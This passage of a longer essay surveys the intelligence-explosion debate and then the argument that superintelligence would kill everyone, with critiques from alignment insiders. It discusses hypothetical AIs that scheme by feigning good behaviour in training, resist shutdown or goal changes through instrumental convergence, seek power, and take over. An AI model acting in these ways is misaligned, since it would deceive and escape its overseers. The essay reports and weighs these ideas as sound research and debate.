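Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. When Yudkowsky quoted the passage in 2013, he stopped just before that condition, although he has spent most of his career on the problem of control. Danger was not Good's main concern, and he opened his paper by declaring that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early.

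The third step is stronger than it looks, because a machine that is better than people at designing machines should be able to improve on their best design, which is itself.

Good called the explosion unquestionable, but the fourth step depends on a premise he did not supply, that the gains from one machine to the next do not shrink too quickly. Suppose the second machine is 10% more capable than the first, the third 5% more capable than the second, the fourth 2.5% more capable than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. If every machine is instead 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth is over a hundred times as capable as the first. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal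 increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

### A simple growth model

A one-line equation makes the disagreement easier to see. Let I stand for an AI's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that ability grows at a speed that depends on how much of it there already is:

dI/dt = I^k

The exponent k says how much an abler system gains from being abler. If k is 0.5, a system with four times the ability improves twice as fast. If k is 1, it improves four times as fast, and if k is 1.5, eight times as fast. When k is 1 the solution is I = e^t, and for any other k it is

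I = (1 + (1 − k)t)^(1/(1 − k))

| k | Ability at t = 1 | At t = 1.9 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite since t = 2 |

From the first column alone, an observer could not tell which row they were in, especially with a rough measure of ability, yet by t = 10 the rows describe very different futures. The equation also does not fix the unit of time, so even a high k could mean a slow start if one unit is a decade.

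Where the model predicts infinite ability, it no longer describes anything real. Something would run out first, perhaps computing power, time for experiments, or useful data. The dispute over the intelligence explosion is mostly about k and how soon one of these limits would start to constrain growth.

### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky added to Good's argument by claiming that the past is a poor guide to k. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, he described recursive self-improvement as a change of equation. When human engineers steadily improve computer chips, for example, the output depends on time, y = F(t). If the output did the engineering instead, the speed of improvement would depend on the improvement so far, and the equation would become dy/dt = F(y). If F is an exponential, y then reaches infinity in a finite time.

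He did not think every loop of this kind would take off. A compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, can compile its own code. It then runs faster but is no better at compiling, so the gains stop. One participant in the discussion replied that it was an open question which AIs, if any, would change the growth equation in the way he described.

He made a bolder claim on Overcoming Bias in the same weeks. When a complicated chain of causes folds back on itself, he wrote, "it should either flatline or blow up", and a slow takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. But in the simple model, every k between 0 and 1 gives growth that does neither, because ability keeps growing forever while its percentage growth rate falls. With k at 0.5, that rate falls from 100% per unit of time at the start to about 17% by t = 10.

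Readers of the blog objected too. Phil Goetz argued that research on any one subject, such as faster chips, brings logarithmic returns, so constant progress needs exponentially growing effort. He thought an AI studying only how to improve itself would face the same problem. Another reader doubted that a machine could design molecular technology within hours, since nobody knew of a much faster way to simulate molecules. Yudkowsky thought the historical record nearly ruled out diminishing returns as severe as Goetz claimed. He also asked why, if the obstacle was some other kind of negative feedback, the AI would not "just stomp on the mechanism".

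In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) was more careful and treated the size of the returns as an unsolved problem. He returned to his old comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, starting with the first man-made one, in Chicago in 1942, although he said that he did not mean it as an argument by analogy. A reactor's behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average, a number Yudkowsky also calls k, though it isn't the exponent above. Below one, the reaction dies away. In Chicago it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out at once with the same multiplication, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

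He then described three possible outcomes for AI:

- **Fizzle.** Each extra unit of performance takes exponentially more work. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into itself gets a gain of about 6.91, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Reinvesting the gain raises this only to about 6.915. Millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one, and life goes on much as before.
- **Combustion.** AIs gradually join a world economy that already improves itself at a steady exponential rate, and growth speeds up without any single AI mattering much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
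- **Explosion.** One AI finds improvements that it can reinvest at once, by rewriting its own software or getting hold of more computers, and pulls away before anybody can build a new chip factory.

He expected the last of these, and his main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection did not take longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than its earlier steps would suggest, so he saw no sign that greater intelligence had become exponentially harder to produce. He admitted that his summary of this evidence was extremely simplified. Humans then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expected its growth to be steeper than ours.

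The evolutionary evidence supports the idea that better minds are not extremely hard to build. It is much weaker evidence about k, because evolution did not use *Homo erectus* to design *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he explains why an AI could do more than human history suggests, but it weakens his evidence as well as his opponents'.

Yudkowsky also thought that Good had required more than necessary, because a takeoff could begin before an AI beat humans at everything. A mind as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's, running very fast in many copies, would surely be enough if an explosion is possible at all, since if it could not build something better than itself, neither could we. An improved compiler would clearly not be enough. He guessed that the threshold was somewhere in between, and said the guess rested mainly on ignorance.

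### One system or many

Hanson conceded more to the argument than many sceptics would. Commenting on the debate, a writer for the economics site Econlib (2013) agreed with him that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that he took superintelligence so seriously. Hanson's gradual takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards, as he predicted that the world economy would double every one to twelve months once machines could do human work.

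His disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether one system could leave all the others behind. Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge breeds knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't pull further ahead every year. He answered that knowledge spreads between countries. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could import what others had already worked out. But early humans kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because their better genes never reached the chimpanzees. The question is whether advances would spread between AI projects, as knowledge does between countries, or stay within one project, as genes stay within a species.

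Hanson thought AI projects were like countries, improving together as they shared content. He argued that a mind's power comes mostly from a huge stock of particular facts and skills, which no small team can create by itself. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights about how to build a mind to matter far more, so a project that found them first could win outright. He also thought Hanson's concepts were too coarse to show the new feedback loop. Hanson replied that any new thing can look unprecedented or familiar depending on the concepts one uses, so the debate was about which concepts fit best.

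By 2013 Yudkowsky had shifted his view slightly. He wrote that Hanson's argument, and the faster improvement of chess programs after programmers began to share their code, had made a takeoff spread over many systems "not completely unthinkable". He still expected a single winner. He also warned that a shared takeoff might not include people, because AIs could exchange improvements that could not be installed in human brains.

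He described the two extremes in enough detail to compare them with what followed. About a decade later, large language models such as GPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text, became the leading kind of AI.

| | One system races ahead | Many systems rise together | Language models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar enough to trade them | Most share one basic design, the transformer |
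| Leading projects | Few | Very many | Few at the front, with others close behind |
| Secrecy | Leaders keep their methods secret | Developers sell or publish them | Mixed: leaders hide many methods, others publish whole models |
| Source of progress | One insight that nobody else has | Many small gains across the field | More computing power and data, and many small gains |
| Size of the lead | A few days become a permanent gulf | Laggards catch up | Usually months |

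Hanson comes out ahead on most rows, and he was also right that content matters, since a language model's abilities depend on the vast amount of human writing it learned from. But in the 2008 debate Yudkowsky mocked Cyc, a long project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer piece by piece, as little better than a dictionary. Language models acquired their content through a general method of learning, and they are much more general than a collection of specialised programs, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Neither man foresaw how far developers would get by scaling up one method. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that AI in the 2010s scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

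The comparison doesn't settle the central question, because Yudkowsky's explosion begins when AIs do the research themselves, and human researchers did most of the work on the language models in the table. A lead of a few months might be harmless at today's pace of progress but decisive if progress were ten times faster.

### How the loop could slow down

Economists have ways of working out what k might be. One common model of research has two drags on progress. Two researchers working at the same time achieve less than twice as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work, and each discovery leaves harder ones behind. If λ measures how well extra researchers add up (1 means perfectly) and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, the equation is

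dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the state of the technology, and δ is a constant. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls over time. Now let A be the efficiency of AI software and let AIs do the research. On a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The powers of A combine to give

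k = 1 + λ − β

Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β, which makes k greater than 1. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, k is 1.1, but if β rises to 0.6, k falls to 0.9. A small change in either number can therefore determine whether growth is explosive, which is one reason intelligent people can study the same evidence and disagree so widely. In the model, the number of copies of an AI grows, but their intelligence stays the same.

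The philosopher Toby Ord lays out these equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and argues that they make runaway growth look easier than it is. They treat improvement as continuous, whereas in practice an AI has to finish designing a successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of each such round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, and ability stays finite however large each improvement is.

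In an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers do the research that makes computers faster. Their speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months, and so on, so it becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, growth is still very fast but becomes exponential. The computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start after four years, and 512 times as fast after five.

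Generation times vary widely. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, while a better method of training models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects that loop to soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks a likely course is accelerating growth as machines take over the work and the loop shortens, followed by fast exponential growth and then a plateau.

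AI progress could plateau early. AI might reach the limits of silicon chips, or of neural networks as a design. It might also lack data about things that people rarely write down, and even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn how the world works. So Good's process could happen and still stop short of the godlike minds in the most dramatic forecasts. Ord doesn't find this reassuring, because even without an explosion, a tenfold speed-up would mean ten years of progress every year.

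### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the most thorough academic attack on the forecast. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes that self-improving systems would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are.

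Thorstad first shows how fast intelligence would have to grow for the claim to hold. If it grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, that would still take twenty years. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks anybody who proposes growth like this needs very strong evidence, because fast growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

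He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept adding people and money while its research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because on these figures alone, falling productivity would not have stopped an explosion. At one doubling every two years, the period covers about 21 doublings. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over that time, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. If the chips themselves had been doing the research, each doubling would also have doubled the research effort, which is far more than the 15% increase needed.

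Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Riley Harris, who summarised the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a bottleneck to the neck of a bottle, which limits how fast liquid can pour out however wide the rest is. In the chip calculation, machines do every part of the work. If people still had to build the factories, or if experiments still took months, researchers who thought faster would have to wait for them. One commenter objected that researchers can substitute one input for another, since those short of data can look for methods that need less of it or use computing power to produce more. How well this works would have to be measured, and the answer may differ from one input to another.

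Thorstad adds that better hardware has not brought proportional gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Studies of chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding have found that exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

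Thorstad finds Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for an intelligence explosion thin. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that a modest difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to an enormous difference in what each could design. Thorstad answers that this shows at most that the thesis held at one point, whereas an explosion needs it to keep holding as intelligence increases. He adds that Turing was probably not the most intelligent person of his time. Bostrom assumed that a roughly constant effort had kept computers doubling in power, when the effort had in fact grown enormously.

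Some commenters thought Thorstad had set the wrong standard for the intelligence explosion argument to meet. One cited economic models by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which growth accelerates without limit despite strong diminishing returns, because AI workers can produce the wealth that pays for more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that diminishing returns were only one of its reasons for doubt, and that an economic boom is a different hypothesis from a jump in intelligence. Another critic reasonably asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would change Thorstad's mind. His argument works well against people who are confident of an explosion, but it shows that one is improbable only if the reader already agrees that the claim is extraordinary.

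### Is intelligence one quantity?

The equations above all treat intelligence as a quantity, an assumption the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects. He says doomers treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He has also attacked the community's reasoning. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained of arguments that proceed by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

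Scott Aaronson, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, describes emails from 2022 in which Pinker and his allies were more struck by the blunders of the language model GPT-3, while Aaronson and Scott Alexander were more struck by its abilities. In October 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that live debates are a poor way to find the truth, and set out his arguments in an open letter.

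Alexander replied in his own letter that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He compares intelligence to size, which is also an imprecise concept. It may be unclear whether a short fat man is bigger than a tall thin one, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than both.

Alexander also offers evidence that abilities go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores across very different tests. Alexander admits that models are better at some tasks than others, but argues that if they keep improving, they should eventually pass people even at the tasks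 models do worst.

He is also right that the sceptics' doubts about particular models became outdated. GPT-3 failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if there are two and somebody adds another, but its successors answered them easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can rank minds, but the equation needs more than a ranking. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate, and the usual rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, measured by the odds of winning. The same record therefore shows linear progress in rating and exponential progress in strength. In the growth model, the first would give k = 0 and the second k = 1, and no fact about chess determines which is correct. Ord points out that a run to infinity would survive this change of scale, because the logarithm of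 a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Some other measures can become infinite without unlimited growth in ability. For example, the average time between a program's mistakes becomes infinite once it gets everything right.

Pinker's separate remark about observation and experiment matters more for the intelligence explosion than the dispute over the word "intelligence" does. The arguments about cruise ships and correlated test scores don't address how long an experiment takes. If experiments limit the pace of improvement, even an AI far more intelligent than its makers could improve only as fast as its laboratory could run them.

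### AI research by AI in 2026

AI systems have started to do some of the work that Good had in mind. Ord lists cases where they found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve existing ones. He calls these minor examples of partial automation.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure. It had earlier said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to its software in May.

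These figures measure Claude's share of the work, but an intelligence explosion depends on how much faster research as a whole becomes. If Claude did its 26% instantly, the other 74% took as long as before, and the tasks had to be done one after another, the company would do its research only about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). On the same assumptions, doubling the speed would require machines to take over at least half the work. The real gain could be larger if tasks run side by side, or smaller if people spend a long time checking the machine's work.

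The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (September 2026), found no acceleration in OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he read as flat. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Alexander cites as a kind of IQ score for AI, has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch AI, the research group that makes it. That is fast progress with no visible upturn, but as with chess ratings, a steady rise in points could be an accelerating one on some other measure.

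Another popular measure is the time horizon, devised by the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have grown exponentially or perhaps faster. Ord warns against reading too much into them, because a model could reach an infinite horizon on routine computer tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to learn as it goes.

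Measurements over a few months or years cannot settle the value of k. On Ord's analysis, whether growth runs away depends on how returns behave throughout the process, so strong returns now could weaken later, and weak ones could recover. He suggests that governments consider requiring the leading companies to report their generation time, which is how long each cycle of the loop takes, especially for the two main stages of training a model. A falling generation time would be a warning sign that might not show up in the total share of work done by machines.

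## The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, and insiders who rejected it

An intelligence explosion would produce a machine far more capable than any person, but that alone would not make it dangerous. The claim that it would kill everyone needs further steps, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, set out for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025).

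Some of the most detailed criticism of those steps came from people who had spent years writing for LessWrong or working on alignment. Several of them expect very powerful AI soon. Most reject the forecast of extinction, or Yudkowsky's certainty about it, but keep much of the movement's way of reasoning.

### The mood of 2022 and the argument of the book

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky began it by saying that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Later that year he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), in *On AGI Ruin*, called it the definitive list of Yudkowsky's rants about why AGI would kill everyone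 "Unless Something Very Unexpected Happens".

Some members despaired after reading the list, but Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote that it made him more optimistic, because he noticed how many of the classic arguments were vague analogies and intuitions about evolution.

The argument of the 2025 book comes down to four claims:

1. Companies will build a superintelligence unless somebody stops them.
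2. Training will not give it the goals its makers intend.
3. Almost any other goal will lead it to gather power and resources, at our expense.
4. If it comes to a conflict, the machine will win.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an immediate halt. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips.

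Few insiders dispute that companies will build such a machine if they can. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes OpenAI and its rivals as trying to do it now, and the companies say much the same. If that first claim is taken as given, the chance that the whole argument holds is the chances of the other three claims multiplied together. A person who gives each of them 98% arrives at 94%, which is roughly the confidence of the book's title. A person who gives each of them 37% arrives at about 5%, a long way from Yudkowsky, without finding any step absurd.

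### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis, one of two older ideas that connect the steps of the argument, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could therefore pursue something worthless or horrible. Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, but Yudkowsky had come to the same view about ten years earlier, when he gave up the belief that a clever enough mind would discover what is right and do it. He later wrote a story, "Three Worlds Collide", about an intelligent alien species that eats its own children and whose word for "good" translates as "to eat children". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, points out that the aliens endorse the practice on reflection and kept it once they were able to change.

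The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not imply that training is as likely to produce one goal as another. Much of the insiders' disagreement with Yudkowsky is about that second claim.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* traces it to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. The usual examples, listed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), are staying in existence, acquiring resources, becoming smarter, and keeping one's final goal unchanged. A machine asked to prove as many theorems as possible would prove more if it had more computers, fewer if somebody changed its goal, and none if somebody switched it off first. So it has a reason to resist interference,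 although its goal has nothing to do with people.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a world full of flourishing people would hardly ever be the best way to achieve a strange goal. They compare this to how we build houses without trying to make the number of stones prime, even though we have nothing against prime numbers.

The argument applies only to a machine that pursues goals. Karnofsky objected early on that developers could build tools instead, but the major AI companies are now openly trying to build systems that make plans and carry them out.

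### Evolution and the training of AIs

Yudkowsky and Soares base their claim that training will give an AI the wrong goals mainly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but nobody looking at them could easily have predicted that we would love ice cream. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network little by little so that it scores better. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to be just as unpredictable, and to show their difference from the intended ones only once the AI has the power to achieve them.

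Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, answered an earlier version of this after Yudkowsky said on the Bankless podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, put his own estimate of doom at around 5%. He thinks the analogy compares the wrong things, and he matches the parts up like this:

| Job | In humans | In AIs |
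|---|---|---|
| Sets up how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections in the brain | Weights, the network's adjustable numbers |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of the neurons | Activations |

Evolution acted on the genome and could not directly adjust what a person had learned. Each generation had to learn nearly everything again. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights, which hold an AI's knowledge and habits.

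This changes what the ice cream example means. On Yudkowsky's reading, evolution trained humans in one environment and they then behaved differently in another, as an AI might after its release. Pope says there were two separate rounds of learning. People in the past learned to like gazelle because eating it was rewarding, and people today learn to like ice cream for the same reason, so both groups behaved as they had learned to. Evolution also could not make our ancestors care about spreading their genes, since they had no concept of genes, whereas an AI that has read much of what humans have written will have a concept of human values.

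Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He doesn't claim this is easy, because developers often use reward functions that were themselves trained, and nobody knows exactly what those functions reward.

He also objects to Yudkowsky's picture of all possible minds as a huge sphere, with humanity occupying a tiny part. He says the minds anyone could build soon are a much smaller set, because few learning methods work well and developers train nearly all their systems on human writing. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters while varying only 40 of them.

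Yudkowsky also gives the example of making a strawberry identical to another down to its cells, without destroying the world. He thinks it would be difficult to give an AI just that goal. Pope replies that developers can instil a behaviour more easily when they have more examples of it. There are plenty of examples of people being helpful and none of people copying strawberries, so he expects helpfulness to be much easier to instil. He concludes that orthogonality is false as a claim about training methods, whether or not it is true of possible minds.

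Pope's argument seriously weakens the evolutionary analogy but does less to show that AIs will turn out well. If an AI learns to do whatever its makers reward, the outcome depends on whether they can tell what they are rewarding, and that gets harder as the work becomes too complicated for them to check.

Yudkowsky first replied that the post was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He later said it was odd to analyse an unscripted podcast meant for beginners, and suggested that critics pick an item from *AGI Ruin*. Pope answered that he had done so seven months earlier, in a post about item 16, on evolution, which had attracted less than 5% as many comments as the new post got in a day. One reader who had given money to MIRI called Yudkowsky's reply "insanely disappointing". Others thought he had already argued with enough capable critics and did not have to answer every new one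 in full. The exchange cleared up one misunderstanding, over a remark about whether GPT-4 improves itself as people use it, but Yudkowsky did not answer the argument about evolution there.

### Counting possible goals

Another argument that a superintelligence would have bad goals relies on counting rather than biology. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Proponents argue that far more goals are incompatible with human survival than compatible with it, so a superintelligence will probably have an incompatible one.

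Carlsmith applied this to scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it plans to pursue other aims later. A schemer can have almost any goal, since passing the tests helps it pursue that goal, while an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest AIs, so other things being equal, one would expect training to produce a schemer.

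Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, applied the same reasoning to an experiment whose result was known. Other researchers had trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. With 19,999 possible sums, about 10^430,096,561 different functions get all 992 right, and almost all of them give nonsense for the rest. A counting argument therefore implies that the network will memorise its examples and fail on everything else, but it learned to solve problems it had never seen.

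Bad solutions exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on new data, and those networks scored almost perfectly on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Networks trained the ordinary way scored 98.5% on new data. So training does not pick at random from all the solutions that fit the examples, and the number of bad solutions is a poor guide to the chance of getting one. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

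Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope had refuted a crude version of the counting argument. Simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so they should be counted more heavily, and a count done that way correctly predicts that networks will generalise. He thinks a proper count still gives a bad result for goals, because "the goal is", with the rest left to chance, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". Good behaviour in training cannot rule out any of the other goals if the AI is clever enough to fake it. One reader had given Belrose and Pope's essay "a very grudging +9" in a LessWrong review, and lowered the score to +1 after reading Byrnes.

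Another reply was that overfitting, a model's tendency to memorise its training examples, was a real problem until people found ways around it. Nobody has had the chance to find ways around scheming, and Yudkowsky thinks there may be only one chance to do so.

An experiment that came up in the same discussion partly supports each side. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to go right whether the coin was there or not. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place in a couple of percent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin. Training had produced the wrong goal, and a small change to the data corrected it, but only because somebody had noticed the problem.

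Belrose and Pope are right that a bare count is worthless, and Byrnes's improved count depends on assumptions about which goals are simple for a neural network, which nobody knows how to check. But Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1% is too low. Refuting an argument for scheming only returns a person to the probability she gave scheming before she heard the argument. Belrose and Pope do add some evidence against scheming, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes smoothly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it gets an opportunity. This evidence is suggestive, but far too weak to justify 0.1%.

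### Turner's theorems about power

Instrumental convergence began as an informal argument, and Turner helped turn it into mathematics. In 2021 he and his colleagues proved that, in an environment the agent can fully observe, the best policy for most reward functions is to stay alive and keep options open.

In a simple example, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different ending. If all four endings, including being switched off, get random scores, each is equally likely to score highest. Switching off is then best only a quarter of the time, and entering the room is best the rest of the time. With 99 doors, switching off is best 1% of the time. The agent usually stays on because most of the endings can only be reached that way, not because it desires power as such.

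Many people took these results as proof that real AIs would seek power. But the theorems concern perfect agents and count across all possible reward functions, whereas nobody trains a perfect agent and developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) addressed the first limitation in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, which extended the result to a range of imperfect decision-makers. They found that a decision procedure tends to seek power if it can be redirected towards many different targets.

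Turner later decided that people, himself included, had drawn the wrong conclusions from his work. He regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems, and has joked that writing two papers of irrelevant counting arguments made him an expert on them. His main complaint is about the word "reward". In the algorithms that developers use, the reward controls how strongly training reinforces each action. The mathematics doesn't make the finished system want reward, but Bostrom and others had reasoned as if the system would want it.

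Another researcher, Richard Ngo, had warned Turner years earlier that it was misguided to study perfect policies at all, because in anything like the real world such a policy would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. Turner argued back at the time, but has since written that he was very wrong to. He still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about a system that plans internally towards a goal.

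Defenders of the theorems can point to later work by Victoria Krakovna, which applies the mathematics to how a trained agent behaves in situations unlike its training, where its aims might be closer to a random draw. Pope and Byrnes disagree about whether they are. Thorstad examined both the informal argument and the theorems, and concluded that neither supports a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to make power-seeking AI a threat to humanity. The strength matters because an agent can want something useful without being willing to do harm to get it, as most people want money but few rob banks.

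Turner's change of mind was limited. He thinks there is almost no case for expecting a language model with light further training to scheme. He excluded systems that people deliberately train to act on their own from this claim, and he worries about people building such agents and giving them large projects.

### Whether there is only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty is the gap between the time before an AI is able to kill everyone and the time after. Before, the AI is also too weak to resist when people change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only on the weaker AI, but the ideas have to work the first time on the stronger one.

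In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer that most technology develops gradually. They founded Mechanize, a company that works to automate labour, and they begin by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. Their commercial interest in the answer is a good reason to check their facts, but their arguments still deserve consideration.

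They place Microsoft halfway along a scale between powerless agents and agents that could take over the world, because no one can simply switch it off but it could not wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to spend a long time in this middle region, where people can see problems and fix them. They cite OpenAI's language models, which became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong, and corrected it in the next version.

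In an appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares had compared the situation to raising dragons in captivity. They argued that the dragons will roast you once they are fully grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that people know something about language models but nothing about how dragons respond to being raised.

The Microsoft example is weaker than it looks, because Microsoft consists of people, who would refuse to help exterminate everybody else. The general point about gradual progress is a good reply to anybody who relies on a sudden jump, but a weaker reply to the fear of scheming. If an AI were only pretending to behave, each version would pass its tests and people would see nothing to correct. Slow progress gives them more time to catch it pretending, provided they have some way to detect it.

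Clara Collier, who calls herself a rationalist and worries about superintelligence, reviewed the book in *More Was Possible* in September 2025. Her main objection is that its argument depends on a sudden leap in AI ability, which Yudkowsky and Hanson had long argued about, but hardly defends that assumption. She found two sentences on it in the introduction. Without the leap, she argues, it is very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. She also recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have spent years there.

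Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. In the LessWrong discussion of *More Was Possible*, a reader pointed out that Sable, the AI in the book's fictional extinction story, considers improving itself but decides it can't yet because it has not solved its own alignment problem. Other rationalists were harsher, and one wrote a long rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Collier answered there that she had used the most extreme wording for the leap and should have been more careful. She still held that the story makes no sense unless the first AGI is radically different from the systems before it.

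An AI could win without an intelligence explosion if it copied itself widely and planned well, as Sable does. However fast AI progresses, some system will eventually be strong enough to win. But "one chance" also means that people won't learn enough from watching earlier systems, and the book needs an argument for that.

Collier thinks these details matter because they lead to different policies. People who expect several competing AIs that grow more capable over years have reason to study current systems and watch for signs of trouble. The chip limit makes sense mainly for people who think such work is hopeless. Scott Alexander described the same split in his *Book Review*. Incrementalists want to stay on good terms with companies and governments, while MIRI believes the public will respond better to a blunt message. He and Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers, although both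 were less certain than its authors. Outside the community, The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed it as partly "third-rate sci-fi". The book still reached number 8 in Apple's nonfiction chart, according to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### What would count as evidence

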